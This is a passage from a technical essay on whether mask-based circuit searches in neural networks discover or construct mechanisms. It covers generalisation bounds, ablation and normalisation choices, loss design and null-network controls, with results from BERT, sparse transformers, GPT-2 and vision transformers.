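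The comparison is uneven because shrinking the probe also limits how much of BERT's output it can use. A probe of rank r reduces the 768 numbers that BERT produces for each word to r numbers. At 1 bit per parameter, 20,000 bits corresponds to a rank between 10 and 25, so a probe of that size discards most of BERT's output. A mask with few switches has no such bottleneck, since BERT's full output is kept when all 72 are on. Some of the gap between the curves is therefore probably due to the information the small probe discards.

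The bigger omission from the count is the output head, the small classifier that Cao and colleagues trained along with the mask. For part-of-speech tagging, it is a single linear layer. If they used the 17 universal tags of their dataset, it has about 13,000 trainable parameters, compared with the mask's 72 switches. Both probes use a head like this, so leaving it out does not bias the comparison between them, but "72 bits" does not cover everything that training could adjust. The missing baseline is the same head on unmasked BERT, which uses no mask bits. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the accuracy comes from the 72 switches.

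### From bits to a guarantee

Learning theory turns a bit count into a limit on memorising. Take one mask, chosen before seeing any data, with the rest of the network fixed. Its error rate on m random examples is probably close to its true error rate, and the chance that the true rate is worse by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). A search picks among 2^b masks, so the chance that any of them is that misleading is at most 2^b times as large. Setting this chance equal to d and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − d,

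$$\text{true error}-\text{training error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/d)}{2m}}$$

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, present this classical result as a form of Occam's razor, in which rules with shorter descriptions generalise better. With m = 10,000 examples (the part-of-speech training set has 12,541 sentences) and d = 0.05, it gives:

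| Bits in the mask | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 0 (one mask, chosen in advance) | 0.012 |
| 72 | 0.051 |
| 191 | 0.082 |
| 7,200 | 0.50 |
| 55,296 | 1.38 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last row guarantees nothing. For a gap of 0.05, the neuron mask would need about 7.7 million examples and the weight mask about 5.9 billion.

The formula gives a higher limit than necessary when the masked network makes few training errors. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a tighter inequality for that case. For a mask with no training errors, this inequality lowers the limit from 0.082 to 0.013 at 191 bits, but only from 0.50 to 0.39 at 7,200 bits.

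The formula is useful for judging whether the search had room to memorise. It covers the worst case, so a large value does not mean that the mask memorised anything. The formula isn't needed to estimate accuracy, because running the finished mask on 10,000 fresh examples estimates the error to within about 0.012, whatever the number of bits.

It also depends on three conditions that circuit searches easily break.

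- The examples must be independent draws, and new inputs must come from the same source. The textbook's illustration is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.
- The frozen weights must not depend on the examples. If the task's examples were also in the network's own training data, the set of available masks was partly fitted to them already.
- The switches must be the only thing that training adjusts.

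The 72-bit guarantee fails the last condition because of the output head. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that bounds of this kind apply to models with continuous parameters. A computer stores every number in finitely many bits, so the head can be included in the count. At 32 bits per number, it adds about 418,000 bits. Even at an optimistic 1 bit per number, the gap for the 72-bit mask rises from 0.05 to about 0.68. The 0.05 gap holds only if the researcher fixed the head before the search. The simplest way to do that is to use the model's own next-word output, as searches on GPT-2 usually do.

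Gao and colleagues also fit a rescaling and a shift to the final scores after pruning, and they write that it is unclear whether this is principled. If these are two 32-bit numbers, they add 64 bits to the total. The 256 tuning runs for each model and task add no bits, because every run ends in a mask from the same set and the formula already covers the whole set. More runs only make the search more likely to find the circuits that the set contains, including constructed ones.

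### What a low count rules out

Suppose that the correct answers were coin flips. A set of 2^b masks can match only so many of them by luck and selection, and the same reasoning as above caps the expected accuracy of the best mask at about ½ + √(b ln 2 / 2m). For a 191-bit mask the cap is:

| Random yes/no answers | Best accuracy, at most |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 58% |

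A 191-bit mask that gets 95% right on 10,000 varied prompts cannot be memorising the answers, so the masked network must be following some rule that is much shorter than the list of answers. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes learning as extracting from a long sample an explanation that takes far fewer bits to write down. On 100 prompts, a perfect score from the same mask would not rule out memorising.

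A low count is also evidence that the ability came mostly from the weights. If a few hundred bits of switches make a network good at choosing pronouns, with no other training, the weights must have supplied nearly everything else. Lotfi and colleagues similarly find that fine-tuning from a pretrained network makes the solution to a new task more compressible.

None of this shows whether a mask discovered a mechanism or constructed one. A mask on the three-unit pronoun model carries at most 3 bits, and its eight settings include both the discovered circuit (C alone) and the constructed one (A alone). High accuracy on names not used in the search would show that the masked network had a general rule, but not that the intact model uses A.

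A mask also needs few bits to build a simple rule. If one of a network's 100,000 units happens to respond to female names, specifying that unit takes 17 bits, whether or not the intact model uses it to choose pronouns.

Held-out data from the same source can't expose the problem either, because a constructed rule that fits the source will also fit new samples from it. Drori's second-name circuit, for example, would pass on any number of new prompts in which the two names have opposite genders.

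A preference for small explanations may select for wrong ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a sparse substitute trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the substitute could match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step rules. The parallel with masks is loose, because a mask cannot write new rules as freely as a trained substitute can. But *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found misleading circuits using masks, in models built to make circuits small.

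### Choosing the units and how many to keep

A mask's capacity depends more on the size of its units than on the fraction it keeps. By Cao's count of 42 million weights, a mask that keeps 1% of BERT's weights can carry about 3.4 million bits, some 60 times the limit for a neuron mask that can keep any number of neurons. Keeping 1% of the neurons lowers that limit to about 4,500 bits. "99% sparsity" is therefore a poor guide to capacity without the number of units, and the bit count is the better figure to publish.

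Sparsity does help once the units are fixed. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a researcher who expects some rules to be more likely than others can give those rules shorter descriptions. If the researcher expects to keep 3% of the units, describing a kept unit takes about 5 bits more than describing a removed one. The size penalty in mask training works like these extra bits, and a large penalty lowers accuracy. When Cao and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ from 1 to 125 on their neuron masks, accuracy on part-of-speech tagging fell from 93.4% to 84.9%, and the score for finding names fell from 87.9 to 50.7.

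A mask that switches whole matrices on or off has little room to memorise, but it can't separate the many things that one matrix does, so the resulting circuit explains very little. A sensible search starts with the coarsest units that could answer the researcher's question and moves to finer ones only if the masked network can't do the task. Gao and colleagues avoid much of this trade-off by training networks so sparse that a few fine units are enough. Their circuit for closing a quoted string has 12 nodes. Specifying 12 nodes out of 100,000 takes about 170 bits, and out of a million about 210.

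The number of examples should follow from the bit count. Keeping the guaranteed gap under 0.1 takes roughly 35 examples per bit, so a 191-bit mask needs nearly 7,000. A template can easily generate that many prompts, but often with many repeats. If it can produce only 500 different prompts, 7,000 random draws will cover nearly all of them, and a test set drawn the same way will contain almost no new ones. Such a test would miss the failure in the textbook's example, where a rule stores a separate answer for each student at a university. The rule can fit any sample of students without error when predicting whether their birthdays fall on odd or even days. If the sample is half the student body, the rule is still wrong at least a quarter of the time on average, because it has to guess for every student it hasn't seen. To catch a mask that works this way, the researcher must set aside some names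 and sentence patterns before the search begins and test only on those.

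## Training choices that let a mask build a shortcut

A bit count limits what a mask can encode, but it doesn't predict which circuit a search will return. In the three-unit pronoun model, unit A alone and unit C alone take the same number of bits to specify, but only C determines the intact model's answer. Whether a search ends at a circuit like A depends partly on choices the researcher makes beforehand, mainly about what replaces a removed unit and what the loss rewards. Some common choices make a constructed circuit smaller or more accurate than the one the model uses, so the search is more likely to return the constructed one.

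### A search for small circuits, and its replication

Much of the evidence comes from one search procedure and an attempt to replicate it. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero. Each neuron in such a model has very few input and output connections, which should make its function easier to identify.

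They then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they trained a mask over the model's nodes. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one number of the running sum. They removed a node by freezing it at its average activation over the training text. The loss combines the circuit's error on the task with its size, and they searched for the smallest circuit that reaches an error of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

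Circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predict code equally well. Performance dropped severely when Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact. They take these results as evidence that the circuits reflect the model's own computation, but say that mean ablation measures this imperfectly and that full confidence would take some form of causal scrubbing. That test replaces a node's activation with its value on a different input, chosen so that the swap should change nothing if the explanation is right.

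Drori's 2026 replication uses almost the same training procedure on much simpler text, the short-story collection SimpleStories. The two models that matter most here have running sums of 1,024 and 3,072 numbers. Drori kept three tasks. Two are the pronoun prompts described earlier, with one or two names drawn from the ten most common in the stories. The third is choosing whether a sentence ends with a full stop or a question mark, and it includes only sentences on which an ordinary model already chose correctly with some confidence.

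The loss covers every word in the vocabulary for the one-name prompts, but compares only the two candidate answers for the two-name prompts and the punctuation task. In the latter two cases, a circuit can score well even if it gives both candidates less probability than some unrelated word.

The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

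### Zero in place of the average

Drori's replication switched from mean ablation, which sets removed nodes to their average, to setting them to zero. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits in all but one of the comparisons across models and tasks, and usually much smaller ones. About 10 nodes were then enough to choose the pronoun with over 95% accuracy, compared with roughly 100 under mean ablation by Drori's estimate. Drori later wrote that the larger circuits might have been more faithful, but this is untested because the replication checked faithfulness only on zero-ablated circuits.

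Zero ablation might give smaller circuits without the mask building a shortcut. If a node is usually inactive, zero is its normal value, while its mean is a small constant that it may almost never take. Mean ablation then adds a small constant signal at every word, and the circuit needs extra nodes to overcome it. This explanation is much weaker for ordinary models, where activations are rarely zero. Li and Janson found that most of the damage from zeroing a component in GPT-2 came from the zero itself, which suggests that zero is often far outside the usual range there.

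Setting nodes to their average values can also disrupt a model. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) did this to a random tenth of the nodes in a vision transformer that classifies photographs, and the model kept only 76% of its accuracy. After pruning had removed 70% of its weights, it kept about half, and after 90%, almost none. Some of this loss reflects information that the averages erased. But a circuit search replaces far more nodes. Zhang's circuits keep about 15% of them, so the later layers receive a combination of constants that no photograph ever produced, and the search looks for a small set of nodes that works under those conditions.

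Removing nodes this way can also leave out ones that matter to the intact model. Drori ablated each node in the intact model to measure its importance, and found that the circuits were missing many of the top 20. These nodes often had dense activations with no clear meaning. Drori suspects that they act like constants that keep the later layers' inputs within their usual range. If so, they matter to the intact model without taking part in the task, and their absence is weaker evidence against a circuit than it seems.

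Zhang's protocol, designed partly in response to Drori's findings, replaces a removed node with its mean activation at the same position in the input sequence, instead of one mean over all positions. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches plus one special token that collects the answer. A single mean would mix that token's activations with those of hundreds of patches and represent neither well.

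A stricter replacement again gives larger circuits. On 20 of Zhang's classes, the unpruned model's circuits contained 15.1% of the nodes under mean ablation, and 19.8% when each removed node was given its value from a photograph of another class. A smaller circuit may therefore only mean that the replacement made the task easier.

### How normalisation rescues a weak signal

Transformers apply layer normalisation before each component and again before the final output. It divides the running sum by its typical size, so the next step always receives a vector of about the same length. This keeps the numbers stable in the intact model. In a masked network, most of the parts that add to the running sum are gone, so the sum is much smaller and dividing by its size amplifies whatever remains.

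Suppose twenty units each add 0.5 to the direction in the running sum that favours "she" over "he", and everything else in the sum has length 100. The sum contains 1,024 numbers, and normalisation rescales it to length 32. Suppose a mask then keeps only one of the twenty units and removes most of everything else, leaving a length of 5.

| | Signal for "she" | Everything else | Signal after normalisation | Probability of "she" over "he" |
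|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10 | 100 | 3.18 | 96% |
| Masked network | 0.5 | 5 | 3.18 | 96% |
| Masked network, intact model's scale | 0.5 | 5 | 0.16 | 54% |

The single unit supplies a twentieth of the signal in the intact model but produces the full answer in the masked network. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model relies on one unit for pronouns, even though that unit alone barely changes the intact model's answer.

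Drori found signs of this in the sparse models. The running sum after the last layer was smaller in the masked networks, so the final normalisation enlarged it more. To remove the effect, Drori ran the intact model on each batch of prompts, saved the divisors used in normalisation, and reused them in the masked network, as in the last row of the table. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

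Freezing the scales did not reliably make the circuits more faithful, though. On two-name prompts where both names had the same gender, which the search had not seen, freezing improved the larger model's circuits but made the smaller model's worse. The result surprised Drori, who suggests that luck in tuning may explain it. All 100 searches for each model and task used settings from a single tuning run, so one model may have received good settings by chance and the other bad ones.

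A wrong rule that fits the training prompts, such as choosing the gender opposite to the second name's, doesn't depend on amplification, so there is no strong reason to expect frozen scales to exclude it. Drori still thinks freezing the scales is the right practice, and the case for it doesn't depend on the mixed result, because without freezing, a search can shrink a circuit by amplifying whatever it keeps.

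Freezing caused a practical problem in Zhang's vision models, where dividing by the saved scale alone made the numbers overflow. Zhang's protocol instead divides by

$$\max(s_{\text{clean}},\,s)$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the intact model's scale on the same image and $s$ is the masked network's own. Normalisation can still shrink a signal that has grown too large, but it can't enlarge a weak one by more than it would in the intact model.

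Zhang trained circuits under this limit, then used Cohen's κ to measure how well their decisions matched the model's with and without it. κ is 1 when the circuit always makes the same decision as the model and 0 when it agrees no more often than chance. For the unpruned model, κ fell from 0.78 with the limit to 0.63 without it. For models with 90% of their weights removed, it fell only from 0.74 to about 0.70. Comparing circuits without the limit would have made the heavily pruned models look simpler than they are. The fall also shows that rescaling changes answers as well as confidence. Multiplying every class score by the same number doesn't change which class comes first, so much of the effect probably comes from the normalisation steps before the earlier components.

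### Removed units that used to cancel

Removing a unit also removes its cancelling effect on other units. In the pronoun model, unit B normally cancels unit A, so a mask that deletes B leaves A to determine the output alone. In response to Drori's results, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a network's weights into simple parts, described the same problem in large networks. According to this researcher, a search with enough parts to choose from can ablate a set that cancels in just the way needed to produce almost any output from very few nodes.

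Mean ablation doesn't fix this. If half the names are female, B's average is zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation are identical in the toy model.

Haider and colleagues, who reject both zeros and means, compare the risk to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. During training, their counterfactual ablation blends each node's activations on the original prompt and on its altered, or corrupted, copy,

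$$h = m\,h_{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,h_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where m is the node's switch. At 1 the node behaves normally, and at 0 it carries the value that belongs to the wrong prompt. Every value comes from a real run, so the activations stay closer to their usual range and normalisation has less to amplify. The removed nodes also push towards the wrong answer, and Haider and colleagues argue that this ensures the circuit consists of components that distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect.

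That guarantee is too strong, because the constructed circuit in the toy model also passes. Suppose the original prompt has a female name and the corrupted prompt has a male name. On the male name, A writes −2, B writes +2 to cancel it, and C writes −2. If the mask keeps only A, the score is A's normal +2, plus B's +2 and C's −2 from the corrupted prompt, or +2 in total. Keeping only C also gives +2. Unit A distinguishes female names from male ones, but the intact model never uses that signal. Patching holds B at its value for the male name, which stops it from cancelling A, just as deleting it did.

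The response to Drori proposed a different remedy, which is to stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once. On each training step, the search keeps the circuit's units on and ablates only a random subset of the rest. In the toy model, this separates A from C. For a female name, with removed units set to zero, the scores are:

| Unit always on | Nothing else on | B also on | A and C on, B off | All three on |
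|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +4 | +2 |

A circuit containing only A fails whenever B is on and C is off. If each of the other units is on half the time, this circuit's average loss is 0.24, compared with 0.10 for a circuit containing only C, so training now favours C, the unit the model uses. Much of the network still runs on most steps, so a unit also can't rely on a shrunken running sum. The researcher who proposed the method says it makes frozen normalisation scales unnecessary.

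An adversarial version searches for the most damaging subset to ablate instead of drawing one at random. In the toy model, this widens the gap, to a worst-case loss of 0.69 for A and 0.13 for C. In a large network, it can also break a faithful circuit. Suppose a faithful circuit gives the right answer a score of +2, and 1,000 other units each add a random +0.01 or −0.01 on any given prompt. Together they add about ±0.3, which is too little to change the answer. But ablating only the units that push the right way leaves about 500 pushing the wrong way, which together add −5 and flip the answer.

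To limit this, the same researcher's method makes the adversarial step choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. Noise that helps on one prompt hurts on another, so no single subset works for all of them. With 100 prompts in the batch, the damage in this example falls from −5 to about −0.4 per prompt, and the circuit survives. The parameter decomposition work moved from full ablation to random subsets and then to adversarial ones for these reasons. However, the response to Drori included no results for learned masks, so the idea remains a well-motivated proposal for circuit searches.

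### Rewarding right answers or the model's own

The replacement values determine which computations the masked network can perform, and the loss determines which of those training favors. A loss based on correct answers rewards the circuit for being right where the intact model is wrong. Drori's larger model got 89% of two-name prompts with opposite genders right, so a circuit can lower its loss by getting some of the remaining 11% right too, which requires computing something the model doesn't. Zhang avoids this by training each class's circuit to reproduce whether the intact model chose that class, regardless of what the photograph shows.

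Training a mask to match the intact model's chosen answer removes that incentive but still rewards excess confidence, as the stronger cancelling pair showed. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which continues their 2024 work, uses this rule in its search method, DiscoGP. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 40%. A circuit that copies these probabilities has a loss of 0.51, while one that gives "Mary" 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours the overconfident circuit, even though its KL divergence from the model is 1.18 and the faithful circuit's is zero.

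Haider and colleagues compared several search methods on GPT-2, and their results on the indirect object task show how much accuracy and output can diverge. Edge Pruning is an earlier method that learns a mask over edges.

| Search method | Accuracy | KL divergence from the intact model | Lead of the right name's score over the wrong one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 95.2% | 0.17 | 3.6 |
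| Haider and colleagues | 95.8% | 0.47 | 5.0 |
| DiscoGP | 93.1% | 6.69 | 8.8 |

The three circuits are almost equally accurate, but DiscoGP's outputs differ greatly from the model's. The size of this difference is uncertain, since Yu and colleagues report a divergence of only 0.020 for DiscoGP on their version of the task. The two teams may have replaced the removed parts differently or compared different sets of words.

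Haider's loss trains the circuit to match the intact model and also to favor the right answer by a required margin. These two goals conflict on prompts where the intact model barely prefers the right answer. This may be why Haider's circuit falls between the others on both measures, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Training a mask to match the full output distribution, with no reward for correct answers, removes both incentives. But this loss depends only on the final output on the training prompts, so it can't distinguish unit A from unit C in the toy model while everything else is off. It also can't rule out Drori's second-name rule unless some training prompts contain two names of the same gender.

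Even the order of the training examples can affect the result. When Zhang ran the search on photographs one class at a time, the unpruned model's circuits came out smaller and less faithful. This inflated the difference in circuit size between that model and one with 90% of its weights removed, which rose from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

Zhang's protocol as a whole passed a demanding check. Zhang removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights without retraining it, then restored only the removed weights inside one class's circuit. Summed over 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage to the model's predictions. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. The circuits came from the model before pruning, so this is good evidence that they contain what the predictions for each class depend on. It does not show that each node in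 a circuit does the same job in the masked network as in the intact one.

### Whether a circuit should work by itself

Yu and colleagues reject patching as a standard, arguing that a circuit is rarely worth discovering if it can't perform the task with everything else switched off. They call a set of edges and weights that can do this a "sheaf". Their method, DiscoGP, trains masks over edges and weights together under zero ablation.

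They argue that patching doesn't really remove anything. On the indirect object task, they compared the edges' normal signals with their signals after ablation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The similarity was 0.943 after mean ablation and 0.996 after replacement with values from another prompt, against about 0.6 for a random baseline. If the "removed" edges still carry almost their usual signal, they may be helping the circuit a great deal.

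Two prompts that differ by one name should produce nearly the same activations, and the difference that decides the answer can be small. At a similarity of 0.996, the vectors still differ by about 9% of their length, and that difference may be exactly the part that encodes the name. Patching removes that part but keeps whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the sentence calls for a name. A patched circuit therefore explains why the model predicts one name over another, but not why it predicts a name at all.

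Older methods found circuits by testing or estimating the effect of patching edges, and these circuits did poorly by Yu's standard. Run alone, they scored 51.6% and 58.3% on the indirect object task, close to chance. DiscoGP's circuit scored 100% with about 2% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights under zero ablation, and it needed slightly more under mean ablation (2.5% and 2.1%). This gap between zero and mean ablation is much smaller than in Drori's sparse models, so we should not expect a tenfold gap in every network.

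DiscoGP's loss also includes a safeguard that a plain zero-ablation search lacks, a term that trains the rest of the network to answer at chance once the circuit is removed. In the toy model, this term rules out A alone, because C still gives the right answer when A is removed. It accepts C alone, because A and B cancel when C is removed.

The safeguard is less convincing in a large network, where a mask can satisfy it by including any unit whose removal badly damages the model. Masking weights also gives the search the kind of freedom that lets masks build abilities in random networks. If DiscoGP's mask covered all of GPT-2 small's 124 million weights, the choice of which 1.8% to keep could encode about 16 million bits. Yu and colleagues cite the lottery ticket hypothesis as encouragement for weight pruning, but Haider and colleagues cite its strong version as the danger.

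One of Yu's findings counts against the idea that these circuits work only when the rest of the network is switched off. Yu merged the masks for pairs of grammar tasks and ran the combined network on each task. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 100%, so each circuit mostly kept working with the other's units active. The added units are only a small part of the network, however, and the original model might still use different units for these tasks.

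The dispute has practical consequences, because a single circuit can pass one test and fail the other badly. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the circuit that makes a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests. They scored a circuit by the fraction it recovers of the gap between the model's behaviour on harmful and on benign requests:

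$$F=\frac{y_{\text{circuit}}-y_{\text{benign}}}{y_{\text{harmful}}-y_{\text{benign}}}$$

Here y measures how strongly the network leans towards refusing. F is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the full model's refusal and 0 if it treats a harmful request like a benign one. F was 0.85 when the nodes outside the circuit took their values from benign requests, but −2.61 when those nodes were set to zero, and the network then leaned towards complying with harmful requests.

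The circuit kept 256 of the model's 364 nodes, so removing less than a third of the nodes was enough to reverse the model's behaviour. Seth and colleagues found the circuit with an attribution method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, rather than by training a mask. This method didn't adapt the circuit to a network full of zeros, so the reversal shows how much damage zeroing can do by itself. Yu and colleagues could reply that a circuit that needs the other 108 nodes isn't a complete account of refusal. The result comes from a single run and fits both readings.

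Scores under patching and zero ablation also differ in other models. Seth and colleagues used the same attribution method on six language models for the indirect object task. Scores were at least 0.91 for every model under patching, but ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2 under zero ablation. On GPT-2, the only one of the six methods they compared that trains a mask by gradient descent showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.49 under patching and 0.71 under zero ablation. A mask search optimises the kept units to work together, so a good score under zero ablation may reflect that optimisation more than the intact model's mechanism.

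Zero ablation is a harsher test than patching, but it is still the better guide for some purposes. Seth and colleagues used nine methods to choose which parts of a model to protect during quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Methods whose circuits scored well under zero ablation tended to preserve more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation for patching scores was 0.23, too weak to distinguish from chance.

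## Running the same search on a network that lacks the behaviour

Choosing the loss and replacement values carefully makes construction less likely, but it doesn't show how much a given search constructs. A researcher can measure that by running the same search on a network that has no mechanism for the behaviour, called a null network, or a reset network if it was made by randomising a trained one. If the search succeeds there, it must have constructed a mechanism, because the network had none to discover.

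### Choosing the null network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time then reported brain regions that predicted the people's emotions, because it made no correction for the number of places it had tested. The paper argues that interpretability methods fail in a similar way when they find explanations in random networks, and it lists several null networks to test them on. The main options are:

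| Null network | What it keeps | What a good score on it shows the search can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight redrawn at random | The architecture | Anything the network learned |
| Encoder redrawn, embeddings kept | The architecture and the learned word vectors | Any learned processing of those vectors |
| Trained weights shuffled | The trained values, in the wrong places | The learned arrangement of the weights |
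| One block redrawn | Everything learned outside that block | Whatever that block learned |
| Early training checkpoint | What the network learned first | What it learned later, including the behaviour |

A null that keeps more of the training gives the search more to work with, so it is harder for the trained network to beat. Redrawing every weight removes much more than the mechanism, so a failed search has many possible causes. For example, the search may have failed only because the word vectors were missing too.

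How the researcher draws the random weights also matters, as it did for supermasks, and a poor choice makes the null too easy to beat. Shuffling the trained weights avoids this problem because it keeps their values.

### Running and comparing the two searches

1. Run the null network without a mask and check that it can't do the task. An early checkpoint may have learned the behaviour already, and a network with one redrawn block may still manage without it. If the search trains a classifier along with the mask, train that classifier on the unmasked null as well, since it may do most of the work.
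2. Recompute whatever the search takes from the network. Mean activations, activations on altered prompts and saved normalisation scales must come from the null itself, because the trained network's values would carry learned information into it.
3. Keep the same target. If the loss rewards matching the intact model, the masked null should match the trained model's outputs. The null's own outputs are noise, and it matches them perfectly with every switch on.
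4. Run the search on several null networks with the same examples, loss, size penalty and number of steps.
5. Compare the masks' scores, sizes and locations, meaning the layers or components in which the kept units lie.

The same penalty rarely gives masks of the same size on two networks, so researchers should compare scores between masks of equal size, or sizes between masks with equal scores. Some null networks will not reach the required score at any mask size, and researchers should report that instead of a size.

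### BERT without its training

Cao and colleagues ran their search for grammatical abilities on the trained BERT, BERT with a randomly reset encoder but its learned word embeddings, and BERT with both randomly reset. The masks switched neurons on and off. For comparison, they also trained the hidden-layer probe described earlier and fine-tuned each network, training all of its weights on the task.

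The tagging scores are the percentage of words tagged correctly. The parsing scores are the percentage of words for which the network finds both the word they depend on and the type of dependency. The scores for names are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed names and false ones.

| Task | Network | Mask | Hidden-layer probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Trained BERT | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
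| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Everything reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Trained BERT | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Everything reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Finding names | Trained BERT | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Everything reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

The clearest result is for parsing, where the mask scores more than 32 points lower when the encoder is random, so the search depended heavily on what the encoder had learned. Fine-tuning a random encoder reached 79.10, so the training sentences contained enough information for a much better parser than masking could produce. This fits the theoretical result that neuron masks on random networks are much weaker than weight masks.

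In tagging, by contrast, a search with no access to anything BERT's encoder had learned scored only six points lower. Many words have the same part of speech wherever they appear, so a classifier that reads the word vectors can get most of them right. Cao and colleagues expected this, since the reset encoder still receives learned embeddings. Even with random embeddings, each word has its own vector, and the classifier can learn which vectors go with which tags. A tagging score of 93.39 is therefore weak evidence about the encoder.

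Cao and colleagues conclude that masks are less able than the hidden-layer probe to learn a task by themselves, but their table supports this less firmly than they suggest. The mask scored far below the probe only for names with everything reset, and about three points below it for parsing. It beat the probe at tagging on both reset networks. More consistently, resetting the encoder lowered the mask's score more than the probe's on all three tasks, so the mask's score depended more on what the encoder had learned.

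The 32-point gap in parsing shows only that learned weights made a better score possible. It does not divide the score into 32 points that the mask discovered and 54 that it constructed, because the search on the trained network could have used a different route from the search on the control network for every sentence it parsed correctly.

The gap also depends on the size penalty λ. Subtracting the encoder-reset score from the trained score gives:

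| Penalty λ | Tagging | Parsing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 32.6 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| 25 | 4.4 | 28.7 | 14.4 |
| 125 | −1.2 | 20.8 | −6.9 |

Under the strongest penalty, masks on the random encoder did better than masks on the trained one at tagging and finding names. Cao and colleagues attribute the reversal to excessive sparsity. A plausible reason is that cutting most of a trained encoder damages the signals it passes on, while a random encoder has little to damage. A researcher who had tried only that penalty would have concluded that training contributed nothing. Comparing masks at several sizes would expose this kind of problem.

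Cao and colleagues also compared which layers the masks kept weights in. On the trained BERT, the masks were concentrated in particular layers, lowest for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for recognising names. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training classifiers on each layer. On the random encoder, the masks spread evenly over the layers, as we'd expect, since those layers all come from the same kind of random draw.

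For these masks, Cao and colleagues chose the largest penalty that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning. On the random encoder, no penalty achieved this for parsing, where the best mask scored 54.9 against 79.1. They must have chosen the penalty there by some other rule, so the two sets of masks may differ partly because their penalties were chosen differently.

The concentration of the masks is still good evidence that learned weights guided the search, but weaker evidence that BERT uses those layers for grammar. BERT learned to fill in missing words and never had to output a part of speech, so the mask and its classifier show where the information is easy to extract. A circuit constructed by the search would also be found wherever the useful features are.

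### Shuffled attention heads

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) used a null network to compare three search methods. The behaviour was induction, in which a model that has seen "Vernon Dursley" earlier in a text completes "Petunia Durs" with "ley". The model had two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP blocks and 305 edges.

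Conmy and colleagues' own method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It removes each edge in turn and uses the KL divergence to measure how far the output moves from the trained model's. If the divergence rises by less than a fixed threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out permanently. The second method, subnetwork probing, adapts the mask training of Cao and colleagues. Conmy and colleagues dropped the trained classifier, used the KL divergence as the loss, and let each switch blend a unit's normal activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt. The third, head importance score for pruning (HISP), ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

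Conmy and colleagues made the null network by permuting the heads' query, key and value matrices within each layer, and the bias terms in any MLP blocks. A head's matrices have to work together, so a head given another head's keys attends to the wrong words. Permuting keeps the average size of the activations in each layer about the same, which drawing new random weights might not. They then measured how closely the outputs of each circuit in the shuffled network matched those of the original trained network.

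All three methods got much closer to the trained model's outputs when they searched the trained network than when they searched the shuffled one. Some of them could nevertheless improve the shuffled network:

| Method | Removed parts set to zero | Removed parts take corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Not reported as able to | Not reported as able to |
| HISP | Able to | Not reported as able to |
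| Subnetwork probing | Able to | Able to some extent |

Conmy and colleagues conclude that HISP and subnetwork probing are "somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist". Subnetwork probing is the only one of the three methods that trains a mask, and it was less successful at finding such circuits with corrupted values than with zeros. That agrees with the worry that zero ablation helps a search construct mechanisms. But HISP trains nothing, so mask training can't be the whole explanation.

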